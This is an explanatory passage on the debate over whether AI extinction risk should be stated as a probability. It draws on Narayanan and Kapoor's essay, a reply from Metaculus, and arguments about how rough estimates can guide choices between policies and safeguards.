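The main reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on the same judgments but leave them unstated. Whether a government restricts AI or leaves it alone, it is acting on a view of the risk. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also noticed that they call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. If that risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions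 would increase it.

Numbers can reveal disagreements that a word like "optimistic" hides. In the essay's example, a US official had described a 15% chance of disaster as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their limit at around 0.015%.

This reply justifies stating probabilities, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust them. The objection is strong when someone uses a single estimate of the probability of extinction to justify a costly policy, because such estimates differ widely and nobody can check them. It is much weaker against forecasts of test scores or laboratory trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones. Rough numbers can also help people choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give different estimates of the total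 damage but still show that the same measure would reduce it most.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that policies should also help if the risk is high. To apply either test, a government has to decide how low and how high the risk might be. Publishing that range would let others challenge it.
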